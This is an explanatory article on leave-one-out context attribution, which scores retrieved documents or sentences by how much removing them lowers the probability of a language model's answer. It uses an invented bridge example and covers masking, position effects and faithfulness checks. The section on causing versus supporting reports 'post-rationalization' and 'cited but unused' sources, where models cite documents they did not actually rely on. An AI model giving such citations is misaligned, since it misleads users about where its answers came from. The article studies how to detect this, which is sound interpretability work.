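# Leave-one-out removal of context sources to explain language model answers

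## What does it mean to say that an answer came from a document?

Leave-one-out removal is a method for explaining how a language model answers from supplied text. An investigator deletes one piece of the text, such as a document or a sentence, and measures how much less likely the model becomes to give its original answer. A large drop counts as evidence that the model relied on the deleted piece. The method is a form of context attribution, which scores each part of the supplied text by how much it contributed to a particular answer. Such scores matter to people who use language models for legal or medical questions, because the systems they use often list documents beside the answer, and the list alone does not show that the model used any of them.

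We will use an invented example throughout. Someone asks a system when the Alder Bridge opened, and the system finds three documents. Document A is a page of county history with the sentence "Work began in 1928, and the Alder Bridge opened to traffic in 1931." Document B is a newspaper report on repairs to the deck, and document C is a walking guide that mentions the bridge in passing. Neither B nor C contains the opening year. The model answers "In 1931."

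### How a model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write text, the system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Question answering works the same way. After the question "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" and a cue for an answer, we would expect "Charles" to be a likely next token, and "Darwin" to be likely after that.

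Since every step yields a probability, the whole answer has one too. Write Q for the question and R for the answer, with tokens r₁ to rₙ. The probability of R is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

p(R | Q, context) = p(r₁ | Q, context) × p(r₂ | Q, context, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | Q, context, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Suppose the model splits "In 1931" into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.94 (invented figures, like all the numbers about the bridge). The whole answer then has a probability of about 0.80.

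These products shrink quickly. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and at eleven hundred tokens ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the result to zero. The standard remedy, given in the lecture notes *Language Modeling* (Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues, 2024), is to take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. For the bridge example, the sum of the natural logarithms is −0.105 − 0.051 − 0.062, or about −0.22. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the answer.

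Logarithms also change what counts as a large effect. A fall of 0.69 in log-probability means that the probability has halved, whether from 0.80 to 0.40 or from 0.002 to 0.001. This is convenient for long answers, whose probabilities are tiny, but it also means that a log-probability score can be large for an answer the model was never likely to give.

To score an answer, the investigator feeds its original tokens back to the model and records the probability of each in turn, without having the model write the answer again. In the experiments in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), sampling produces the original response, and every later calculation forces the same tokens into the model's input. If the model wrote a new answer each time, the investigator would be comparing the probabilities of different texts.

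### What goes into the context, and how finely to divide it

The context is the text that the model receives along with the question. In many systems it comes from retrieval-augmented generation, a technique introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). The system searches an external store for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can use information absent from its training data (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, *AttriBoT*, 2024).

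In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, for example, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) split Wikipedia into 100-token chunks and added the page title to the start of each. For each question, a keyword-based ranking formula selected 30 chunks and a second ranking model reordered them. The top five then went, with the question, into Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents.

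A source is one removable part of the context. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any subset of the context's tokens, so it might be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word. The right granularity depends on the application. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) also includes worked examples in the prompt and earlier dialogue.

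With whole documents as sources, an investigator can learn that the county history mattered for the bridge answer. To learn which line mattered, the investigator must treat each sentence as a source, which requires more deletions but can narrow the search considerably. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, two of which appeared to account for most of the answer. Coarse and fine scores tend to agree, at least on the data that Liu and colleagues examined. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents, they found a correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the summed scores of its sentences. An investigator can therefore often start with paragraphs and divide only the promising ones.

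### Causing an answer and supporting it

If a language model writes that a bridge opened in 1931, saying that the answer came from document A can mean either that the document led the model to write 1931 or that it supports the claim. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, observed that two research communities were using "attribution" for these different relations. They called the first contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused the answer, and the second corroborative attribution, which identifies the sources that support what the answer says.

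A test of support needs only the claim and the source. It can require a word-for-word match or only that the claim follow logically from the source. Worledge and colleagues point out that the same sources would corroborate the output if a different model had produced it. A test of cause requires running the model under changed conditions. In Worledge and colleagues' 2023 framework, the candidate causes were training documents, and the test compared the model with one trained without the document in question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied this causal, or "contributive", notion to documents in the context, where the comparison takes far less computation because the investigator can run the same model on a shorter input.

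When a model misreads a document, the document can cause an answer that it doesn't support. Suppose the model answers "In 1928" because it mistook the year work began for the year of opening. Document A caused this answer, since the model would have had little reason to produce 1928 without it, but document A contradicts the answer. A search for supporting sources would find nothing, while a contributive method would lead to the sentence the model misread, which somebody trying to correct the mistake would want to see. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this kind of case as a reason for studying causes.

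A document can also support an answer without having caused it, and this case is harder to notice. A model can state many facts without any document, using what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge). In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model asked "What is the capital of Germany?" may answer "Berlin" from parametric knowledge and then cite a retrieved document that contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The citation is correct, and a model that had used the document would have produced the same one. Wallat and colleagues call this behaviour post-rationalization. They call a citation "faithful" only if its document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. Citing the document behind the "1928" answer would not be faithful by this definition, because the document caused the answer but did not support it.

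In the reverse case, a cited document supports the answer but the model did not use it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) puts the frequency of this at between 1.2% and 15.7% of citable claims, depending on the model. A reader who looks up document A and finds 1931 there has good evidence about the bridge whether or not the model used the document, so the paper goes a little far in holding that a passage which did not produce a claim cannot confirm it. But the reader still has no evidence of whether the system would have given a different year had the document contained one. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. When a retrieved document overlaps with the training data, an answer that agrees with the document may not have depended on it, and the output looks the same either way.

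Some current systems select citations only by whether the documents support the answer. In *MegaMem* (2026), a retrieval system for very large collections, a separate module takes the finished answer and selects the documents that directly support its claims. Switching the module off left answer quality unchanged but raised the average number of reported documents from 2.31 to 5.00. The shorter list is easier to check, but the module receives only the answer and the retrieved evidence, with no record of how the model used that evidence to produce the answer. It therefore cannot distinguish a document that the model used from one that only agrees with the answer.

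One could also ask the model where its answer came from. In an example from *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026), a model names Paris as the capital of France both with a supporting document and with an irrelevant one. When asked afterwards for the source of its answer, it replies "context" in the first case and "knowledge" in the second. The researchers traced such replies in four models to internal state stored while the model was answering, and found that removing the document afterwards never changed the reply. They do not claim that the replies are accurate in general.

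### Removal as a test of cause

A more direct approach is to say that a source mattered if the answer would have been less likely with the source removed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which removes one circumstance, keeps the others and checks whether the outcome changes. Psychologists call this a subtractive counterfactual. The causation here concerns only the model, so document A may have caused the model to write 1931 even though it had no part in the opening of the bridge.

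Leave-one-out removal measures whether the original answer becomes less likely, rather than whether the answer changes, because likelihood gives a continuous score. Worledge and colleagues considered both standards for training documents. Under the standard based on changed answers, a document counts as a contributor if the model trained without it gives an answer that no longer supports the original. Suppose the original answer for the moon's diameter is "3,475 kilometers". The document counts if the new answer is "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it is "3,475,000 meters". This standard accounts for meaning but misses any effect that doesn't change the output. Measuring how well the model still predicts the original answer picks up small shifts but ignores meaning. The probability of "In 1931" can fall because another year has become more likely, or because the wording "It opened in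 1931" has.

Researchers deleted words from the inputs of text classifiers years before anyone applied the idea to retrieved documents. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased one word at a time from film review sentences and calculated the relative change in the log-likelihood that three small neural networks gave to the correct sentiment label. Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" had some of the highest scores. Other words had negative scores because the classifier did better without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", an insult that the reviewer had meant as praise. The researchers also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the classifier's decision, an early case of removing several pieces of text together.

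Li and colleagues scored each word by its effect on the correct label, whereas context attribution scores each source by its effect on what the model actually wrote. This difference matters in the misreading case, where document A would look helpful or useless if scored against the correct answer. Scoring it against the model's own answer shows that the error came from it.

By 2020 the approach was common enough that Covert and colleagues could fit 26 existing methods into one framework. They describe each method by three choices: how it removes part of the input, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it combines the results into a score for each part. In 2024 Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced the term "context attribution" and made removal the standard for judging it, on the grounds that if a source really led to a response, removing it should substantially affect that response.

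Leave-one-out scores and the more elaborate Shapley values share the same answers to the first two of those questions. Both delete the text of a source outright, and both watch the log-probability of the original answer. A single piece of notation covers them. Let S be any set of sources. Then v(S) is the log-probability of the fixed answer R when the context contains only the sources in S, in their original order:

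v(S) = log p(R | Q, S)

An investigator may care about only one phrase in a long answer, such as a year. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then score only the tokens in that phrase and treat the earlier part of the answer as given, so that the score does not depend on how the sentence begins.

v(S) is best read as a measure of how one model behaves on one input, not of how much information the sources hold about the answer. Covert and colleagues prove an information-based interpretation for classifiers, but it requires an optimal model and a form of removal that averages over the plausible values of whatever is missing, and deleting a document from a prompt guarantees neither.

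In the bridge example, v({A, B, C}) is −0.22, the log-probability worked out above for "In 1931". With no documents, the model has only the question and its parametric knowledge. If it then gives "In 1931" a probability of 0.01, v(∅) is −4.61, and the three documents together have made the answer about eighty times more likely. Three documents form eight sets, counting the empty one, and v has a value for each. Leave-one-out removal uses four of these values, and the score of document A, for instance, is v({A, B, C}) minus v({B, C}). The Shapley value uses all eight.

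## How is the leave-one-out score calculated?

Liu and colleagues define the leave-one-out score of a source sᵢ as the log-probability of the original answer with the full context, minus its log-probability without that source:

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | Q, all sources) − log p(R | Q, all sources except sᵢ)

In the shorter notation this is v(all sources) − v(all sources except sᵢ). The calculation has five steps:

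1. Give the model the question and the full context, let it write an answer, and keep the tokens of that answer.
2. Add up the log-probabilities of those tokens.
3. Delete one source from the prompt and put the same answer tokens after what remains.
4. Run the model over this text and add up the log-probabilities it now assigns to the answer tokens.
5. Subtract the second sum from the first, restore the source, and repeat from step 3 with the next one.

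Step 4 takes much less time than writing an answer. A model has to run about a hundred times in sequence to write a hundred tokens, but when the tokens already exist, a single run (a forward pass) returns the probabilities at every position. A context with n sources therefore needs n + 1 forward passes, one for the full context and one for each removal. If the system recorded the probabilities while it wrote the answer, it can skip the first pass.

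Both sums should use probabilities from the model's complete distribution. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which gives those tokens a probability of zero, and zero has no logarithm. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* that such cutoffs can cause errors unless the same tokens are kept before and after the text is removed.

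### The three documents about the bridge

Suppose that the newspaper report, document B, also gives the length of the Alder Bridge, and that the model answers "1931" instead of "In 1931". Document A is still the only one with the opening year, and the walking guide, document C, is still irrelevant to the question. With invented probabilities for the new answer, the calculation looks like this:

| Documents in the context | Probability of "1931" | Log-probability | Score of the missing document |
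|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 | −0.105 | |
| B and C | 0.09 | −2.408 | A: 2.30 |
| A and C | 0.88 | −0.128 | B: 0.02 |
| A and B | 0.91 | −0.094 | C: −0.01 |

Document A's score is 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten, because removing A makes the answer ten times less likely. Raising e to the power of a score gives this ratio, so a score of 4.61 would mean a factor of about 100, and B's score of 0.02 means a factor of about 1.02. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they are not shares of the credit.

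The investigator chooses how large a score must be to matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a source relevant if removing it makes the response at least twice or at most half as likely, which corresponds to a score of at least 0.69 in either direction. Document A easily meets this threshold, but B and C do not. They counted the relevant sources for statements that Llama-3-8B made in news summaries and answers to questions, and often found only a few, even when the context had many sources.

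Document C has a negative score because the answer was slightly more likely without it. A difference of 0.01 is too small to mean much. Liu and colleagues found that even two mathematically identical ways of computing the scores gave slightly different values, because rounding errors accumulate during a forward pass.

Larger negative scores are more informative when the documents disagree, because they show which documents made the model's answer less likely. Suppose C gave the opening year as 1928, and the probability of "1931" was 0.60 with all three documents and 0.90 without C. The score of C would be the logarithm of 0.60/0.90, or −0.41.

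Negative scores have a lower limit, however. Removing a source can raise the probability of the answer to 1 at most, so no score can be lower than v(all sources). For an answer with a probability of 0.90, the limit is −0.11, no matter how strongly a document contradicts the answer. Someone who uses negative scores to find contradicting documents can therefore easily miss one when the answer's probability is high.

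### Scoring one statement in a longer answer

Most answers are longer than a year, and different parts may depend on different documents. The score for a single statement, from token i to token j, uses the probability

p(rᵢ, …, rⱼ | Q, context, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

in place of the probability of the whole answer. In their experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues split each response into sentences and scored every sentence separately.

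Suppose the model answers, "The Alder Bridge opened in 1931. It is 240 metres long." The scores might be as follows (again invented):

| Removed document | First sentence | Second sentence | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Each row adds up exactly because the log-probability of the whole answer is the log-probability of the first sentence plus that of the second given the first. Only the sentence scores show that somebody who wants to check the opening year should look at A, since the last column alone suggests that B mattered more.

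Because the score treats the earlier text as given, it can miss a source's influence through that text. If the answer mentioned 1931 again, the model could copy the year from its own first sentence, so removing document A would barely lower the probability of the second mention. A low score for a late statement is therefore weak evidence that a source had no part in it. It is safer to score a fact where the answer first mentions it.

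An experiment by Flemings and colleagues fits this explanation. They removed the whole context from prompts to OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, and measured the change in log-probability at each position in responses of up to 50 tokens. The change was largest over roughly the first ten tokens. They suggest that as the response grows, the model relies more on its own earlier words and on knowledge stored in its parameters.

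### Adding up or averaging over tokens

Summing log-probabilities over an answer lets very small changes add up. If removing a document lowers the log-probability of each token in a 200-token answer by 0.01, perhaps because a slightly different style becomes more likely, the score is 2.0. That is close to document A's score of 2.30, even though document A supplied the only fact in its answer.

Changes in different tokens can also cancel. If a removal makes one token less likely and another more likely by the same factor, the leave-one-out score is zero. Flemings and colleagues add up absolute changes instead, because they want to estimate how much private information an answer leaks, and a change in either direction counts as leakage. When Llama 3 8B summarised news articles, removing the whole article produced a large average total change of 64.61 over responses of at most 50 tokens. A total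 of absolute changes doesn't show whether a document made the answer more or less likely.

One could also divide the sum by the number of tokens, as *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* does (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024). Averages are easier to compare between short and long answers, but they dilute effects that fall on a few words. In a 100-token answer, a drop of 2.30 on the year becomes 0.023, about the score of the unimportant document B in the short answer.

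The choice doesn't affect the ranking of the sources for a single answer, because averaging divides every score by the same number. It matters when an investigator applies one threshold to answers of different lengths. Scoring short statements reduces this problem under either convention.

### Documents, sentences and the number of runs

A document's score measures the effect of removing all of it, while a sentence's score measures the effect of removing only that sentence. If only one sentence in the county history gives the opening year, that sentence should score close to the document's 2.30 and the other sentences close to zero. If a photo caption in the same document repeats the year, the sentence and the caption may both score low even though the document scores high.

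Removing a larger piece of context can also have a larger effect. Flemings and colleagues removed stretches of 4, 8, 32 and 128 tokens from biomedical texts and found that the peak effect on OPT-1.3B rose with the length of the stretch. So it makes little sense to rank a sentence from one document against the whole of another.

Sentence scores are also expensive, because every forward pass covers nearly the entire context. When a context of equally long sentences doubles in length, the number of passes doubles and so does the length of each, so the computation grows about fourfold. Liu and colleagues started from this problem. They worked with two large models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, in versions trained to follow instructions, and three sets of questions with supporting text:

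| Dataset | Context | Sources | Average number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | One Wikipedia article | Sentences | 50.1 |
| HotpotQA | Several Wikipedia passages | Sentences | 41.2 |
| QASPER | One research paper on language processing | Paragraphs | 38.2 |

They used about a thousand questions from each dataset. To keep the exact calculation practical, they cut the SQuAD articles to ten paragraphs and dropped research papers with 60 or more paragraphs. Even so, each HotpotQA question needed an average of about 42 forward passes through a 70-billion-parameter model.

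One study measured how well faster methods could reproduce a large model's exact leave-one-out scores. Because a few sources usually account for most of the effect, the comparison focused mainly on those. A statistical outlier test selected the sources whose exact scores were far above the rest, and each faster method was judged by how near the top it ranked them. The study's shortcuts, which include reusing stored calculations and having a smaller model do the scoring, were sometimes more than 300 times faster than the exact calculation and still reproduced the exact scores better than earlier methods did.

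This test assumes that the exact leave-one-out scores are worth recovering. A shortcut that passes it reproduces those scores, including any errors in them about what caused the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead compared leave-one-out with their own method, which fits a regression to the effects of random removals. One of their tests removes the sources that a method ranks highest and measures the fall in log-probability. If the test removes only one source, no method can score higher than leave-one-out, because its top source is by definition the one whose removal causes the largest fall. Another method may score higher when the test removes several sources together.

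### Measuring the change in the whole distribution

The log-probability of an answer depends only on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Removing a source may also change the probabilities of the other tokens it could have written at each position. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called ARC-JSD that includes these changes. It removes one sentence at a time and holds the answer fixed, as in leave-one-out removal, but compares the full next-token distributions before and after each removal.

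The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the distribution with the full context, P′ the distribution without the sentence, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, P′) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(P′ ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(t) log₂ (P(t) / M(t))

and the sum runs over all possible tokens t. The result is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no token in common. ARC-JSD calculates it at every position in the answer and adds up the results.

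If "1931" is a single token in the bridge example and the model's only alternative was "1928", the divergences are about 0.55 bits for document A, 0.0007 for B and 0.0002 for C. The ranking is the same as before, but C now has a positive value even though removing it made the answer more likely, because a divergence measures the size of a change and not its direction.

The two measures can also disagree. Suppose that the model gives "1931" and "1928" a probability of 0.50 each and answers "1931". Removing a document leaves "1931" at 0.50 but moves the other half to "1935". The leave-one-out score is zero because the probability of the model's answer did not change, while the divergence is 0.5 bits because the alternative answer did. The log-probability therefore seems the more direct measure for explaining a given answer.

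The divergence has an advantage when removing a source makes a token nearly impossible. If the token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.000001, that adds 13.1 to a leave-one-out score and can outweigh every other token's contribution, whereas the divergence at any one position never exceeds 1 bit. The total can still grow with the length of the answer, because the limit applies to each token separately.

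Scores for single tokens show which parts of the answer a sentence affected. In one example, Qwen2-1.5B answered "A mosquito has two wings" from a passage that mentions "a pair of wings". The divergence was largest at "two", the word that gives the answer.

In tests on four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, ARC-JSD found the sentence that human annotators had marked as evidence more often than competing methods did, by about 10.7% on average. The competing methods included the regression method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, and a separate comparison covered other distances between distributions. Neither comparison included the plain fall in log-probability, which could have been computed from the same runs, so the results don't show that the divergence is better. The two scores may often agree on the top sentence, since removing the sentence with the highest divergence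 also caused the largest drop in the likelihood of the answer.

Li and colleagues suggest that if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, roughly the level of noise, the system should report that it used no passage as evidence. This is better than naming the highest-scoring sentence anyway, but the report can be wrong, because every score can also be this low when two documents contain the same fact.

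### When the provider returns only text

All of these measures require the model's probabilities, which some providers restrict access to. Flemings and colleagues studied only open models for this reason. An investigator who can see only the model's text can still remove a source, have the model write a new answer and compare it with the old one.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several ways to measure how similar the two answers are. One represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and compares the lists. BERTScore makes a similar comparison word by word. Another uses a separate model to estimate whether one answer logically implies the other. The leave-one-out score is the fall in similarity, so it is zero if the answer stays the same.

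Such comparisons account for meaning, but they may miss a change in a key fact. For example, they may rate "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1928" as very similar because only one word differs.

Sampling adds noise as well. A model that samples its tokens can give two different answers to the same prompt, so a new answer may differ from the old one even if the removed source had no effect. The investigator therefore has to regenerate the answer many times, both with the source and without it. In the bridge example, removing document A lowers the share of answers containing "1931" from about nine in ten to about one in ten, which a dozen or so answers of each kind would reveal. Removing document B lowers the share only from 0.90 to 0.88, and it would take about 2,000 answers with B and another 2,000 without it for that difference to reach twice its standard error. If the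 probabilities are available, two forward passes give the same information directly.

Making the model always choose the most likely token removes most of the randomness, but also most of the detail. The answer would stay "1931" if either B or C were removed, so both would score exactly zero.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on DistilBart and Flan-T5-Large, two older models with fewer than a billion parameters each, and found that rankings of sources based on log-probabilities clearly differed from those based on text. Among the text-based scores, BERTScore gave the rankings closest to those from log-probabilities. Explanations based on log-probabilities did well on every measure the researchers used to judge them, and the researchers recommend log-probabilities wherever a provider supplies them.

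In contrast, 88 machine-learning practitioners surveyed at a large technology company thought that explanations based on BERTScore better captured how the model had produced its summaries. However, they were judging by appearance, since they saw highlighted text and could not test what the model had used.

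## What can distort the score besides the loss of the removed information?

In the bridge example, document A's score of 2.30 may reflect more than the value of one fact, the year 1931, because deleting a document also shortens the prompt, moves the text that came after it and can change how the model processes the remaining text. These side effects can raise or lower a score. Some of the deleted information may also stay in the prompt because the model's own answer repeats it, which pulls the score towards zero.

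### Broken references

Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context with three sentences: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." "He" refers to Charlie, but removing the second sentence makes it refer to John, so the third sentence becomes a false claim about John's travels.

Suppose someone asks who visits San Francisco, and the model answers "Charlie". With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

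| Deleted sentence | Probability of "Charlie" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| John lives in Boston. | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Charlie lives in New York. | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| He sometimes visits San Francisco. | 0.40 | 0.81 |

The sentence about New York scores highest, although it doesn't mention San Francisco. Part of its score reflects lost information, since that sentence identifies who "He" is. But deleting it also turns the third sentence into evidence for "John", which adds to the score. The only sentence about San Francisco scores much lower because without it the model can still guess between two names.

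One fix is to replace "He" with "Charlie" before dividing the text. Deleting the second sentence would then hardly matter, and the third would get most of the credit. However, the editing can introduce mistakes, and the scores then describe how the model responds to the edited text. Larger sources also help, because a pronoun and the name it refers to are usually in the same paragraph. Smaller sources make the problem worse. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as sources, their scores predicted the effects of removals less well, which they suggest may be partly because words depend on each other more strongly. Whole documents seldom depend on each other in this way, but emails in a thread or consecutive chunks of one web page can.

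### Position, order and numbering

Deleting document A moves B and C to the front of the prompt. Deleting C leaves A and B in place but brings them closer to the question if it comes last. If the prompt numbers its documents, the investigator also has to renumber the rest or leave a gap. Leaving a gap is safer, because a phrase in the answer such as "according to document 2" becomes less likely once document 2 is called document 1.

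The evidence on how much order matters is mixed. *ReFilter* (2026) shuffled the retrieved text and found that standard retrieval-augmented generation lost more performance than its own method did. *Stable-RAG* (2026) is about false answers caused by the order of the documents. In *OpenDecoder* (2026), a model performed better after training with the documents in reverse order, perhaps because the most relevant ones were then closest to the question.

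Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, found less cause for concern about position. They gave three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters ten documents at a time and scored the documents by removing different sets of them. High scores tended to be near the start of the prompt when five retrieved documents came before five random ones, and near the end when the random documents came first. In shuffled prompts, the scores depended on content rather than position. But the documents averaged only about 50 to 90 words, and the researchers suspect that short prompts explain why they did not see the preference for early text that others have reported. Deleting a long report moves the remaining text much further, so these results are only weak evidence that the shift is harmless for long documents.

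Position effects matter most for small scores. If moving document A changes the log-probability of "1931" by 0.05, an effect of that size could account for all of document B's score of 0.02 but very little of A's score of 2.30.

### Contexts that the model seldom sees

*Noiser* (2025) warns that even minor changes to a text can make it unlike the text a model was trained on. Removing a source may then make the answer less likely because the prompt is unusual, regardless of what information was removed.

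How strange the prompt becomes after a removal depends on the size of the source. A prompt with two documents instead of three is still ordinary, and a paragraph missing one sentence may only read a little abruptly, but a sentence missing its verb is broken. The prompt's instructions also matter. If they tell the model to answer only from the document below, and the investigator deletes the only document, the model may start to favour a reply such as "No document was provided". The score then partly measures this shift towards refusing.

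### Deletion, replacement and masking

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe deletion as a design choice and mention a placeholder as an alternative. The main options differ in what they keep the same:

| Method | What it holds constant | What it introduces |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The wording of the other sources | A shorter prompt and new positions |
| A short note such as "document removed" | The number and order of the documents | A hint that something is missing, and smaller shifts in position |
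| Blank or padding tokens of equal length | The length of the prompt and every position | A long run of tokens that the model has rarely or never seen |
| Unrelated text of equal length | Length, positions and ordinary prose | New content that may distract the model |
| Masking the source's tokens | Length, positions and the source's own tokens | Gaps in what the model can read |

Masking removes a source by blocking attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes a new one. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) sets the attention scores of the removed tokens to zero. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) also masks text in place, which keeps the scored statement at the same position in every run. The mask has to stop every later token from attending to the removed text. If it blocks only the answer tokens from attending to document A, they can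 still pick up A's contents from a later document B, whose tokens have already attended to A. Masking also requires access to the model's internals.

Researchers disagree about whether a special token can stand in for removed text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token, arguing that this removes their meaning without making the input unusual. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a mask token works for its own model, which learned to fill in masked words, but not for models trained to predict the next token, which never learned a token that means "no information here". The second argument seems stronger for most chat models, since a token can stand for missing text only if training gave it that meaning.

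Randl and colleagues compared four such replacements in a gradient-based method for explaining two retrievers, which are models that find documents. A token for unknown words gave the most faithful explanations for both. The mask token ranked second for one retriever and last for the other, so a replacement that works for one model may not work for another.

*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent comparison of ways to hide a source from models that write answers. It studied models that take text, images, audio and video, and hid one randomly chosen text passage at a time. Replacing the passage with blank tokens lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.03. Replacing each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with an average embedding lowered it by 1.70, whichever passage was hidden. That makes each token about five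 and a half times less likely. By comparison, blanking the passage or image that the paper's own method ranked highest lowered the figure for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by 0.31. The average embedding therefore lowered the figure far more than losing an important source did.

For audio and video, the two replacements gave similar results once the researchers subtracted the effect of hiding random parts. They did not test deletion, so the experiment doesn't show whether blank tokens are better than deleting the text.

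None of the equal-length methods repairs a broken reference. If the sentence about Charlie is blank or masked, John is still the only man "He" can refer to. Deletion is probably a reasonable default for whole documents, because prompts with fewer documents are common. Equal-length replacements are more useful when a source is long or the order of the documents seems to matter.

### When the answer already contains the fact

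Once a fact is in the answer, the model can repeat it or draw new conclusions from it without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the second case with a context that mentions a person born in 1990 and the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on the context, but the model can work it out without the context once the birth year is in the answer.

Suppose that removing the source lowers the probability of the first sentence from 0.80 to 0.02, and the probability of the second, given the first, from 0.95 to 0.93. The first sentence then has a score of 3.69 and the second a score of 0.02. Someone who scored only the second sentence would conclude that the model had not used the source for the man's age.

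Text the model has already generated can keep an answer likely after its source is removed. This is more common when models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning includes "Document A gives 1931", the final answer "1931" will stay likely after Document A is removed. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces tokens in the question with padding and keeps the generated reasoning fixed, because its goal is to explain that reasoning. Explaining only the final answer requires a different approach.

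Scoring the fact where the answer first mentions it still takes the least compute, because it needs no extra runs. But somebody has to find the right earlier statement, which is easy when the answer repeats a year and harder when it combines several facts. The age of 34, for example, depends on the current year as well as the birth year.

Scoring the whole answer avoids the search. In the example, the total is 3.71, so the source clearly mattered. But the total would be just as high if the second sentence had nothing to do with the year of birth. The total also includes every other effect of the removal.

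A more informative fix is to treat earlier statements in the answer as sources too. The investigator removes "He was born in 1990." from the answer and checks whether "34" becomes less likely. If it does, the investigator then scores the removed sentence against the documents. This traces the age to the year of birth, and then to the document.

Tang and colleagues built a system that does this for conversations. It starts from a statement, scores all earlier messages and keeps up to three. If the model wrote one of these, the system repeats the search from that message, stopping when it reaches a message from the user or the system prompt. The researchers tested several scoring methods, including Cohen-Wang and colleagues' regression on random removals. With that method, a single search found 38% to 41% of the original sources in one set of conversations, and the repeated search found 83%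 to 85%. In a second set with longer chains, the single search found 22% to 28%, and the repeated search found 76% to 80%.

These gains are large, but language models produced the reference answers and humans checked only some of them. The percentages therefore measure agreement with an annotation, which may differ from what caused the text. Removals also make tracing slow. Each search took 64 forward passes, and the average time per statement on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 9.5 to 23.3 seconds in the first set and from 25.5 to 70.0 seconds in the second.

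The system traces from message to message, and the researchers leave tracing within a single message to future work. The idea is therefore less well tested on the sentences of one answer, as in the example about age. An early mistake can also send the rest of the search to the wrong source.

### Checks that a user can run

The score can be distorted if the two sums are computed in different ways, so this is worth ruling out first. Probabilities recorded while the model wrote its answer may not match those from a later run. Yan and colleagues had models always choose the most likely token and then fed the responses back. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the token it had written was still the most likely one at only 81% to 88% of positions, because of rounding during generation. They avoided the problem by comparing two later runs, one with the source and one without it.

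To check for order effects, the investigator can shuffle the documents and recalculate the scores. Three documents have six possible orders, and each order needs four forward passes, so checking them all takes 24. With more documents, a few random orders will give a rough idea of how much the scores vary. If document A's score stays between 2.1 and 2.5 while B's stays between −0.06 and 0.07 (invented numbers), only A's score is clearly different from zero.

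A control removal estimates how much of a score comes from removal itself. The investigator removes an irrelevant source of about the same length and compares the two scores. Document C can serve as a control for A if the two are equally long, and its score of −0.01 suggests that shortening the prompt explains almost none of A's 2.30. The control is better if the irrelevant document is put in A's place at the front, because deleting C from the end doesn't move A or B.

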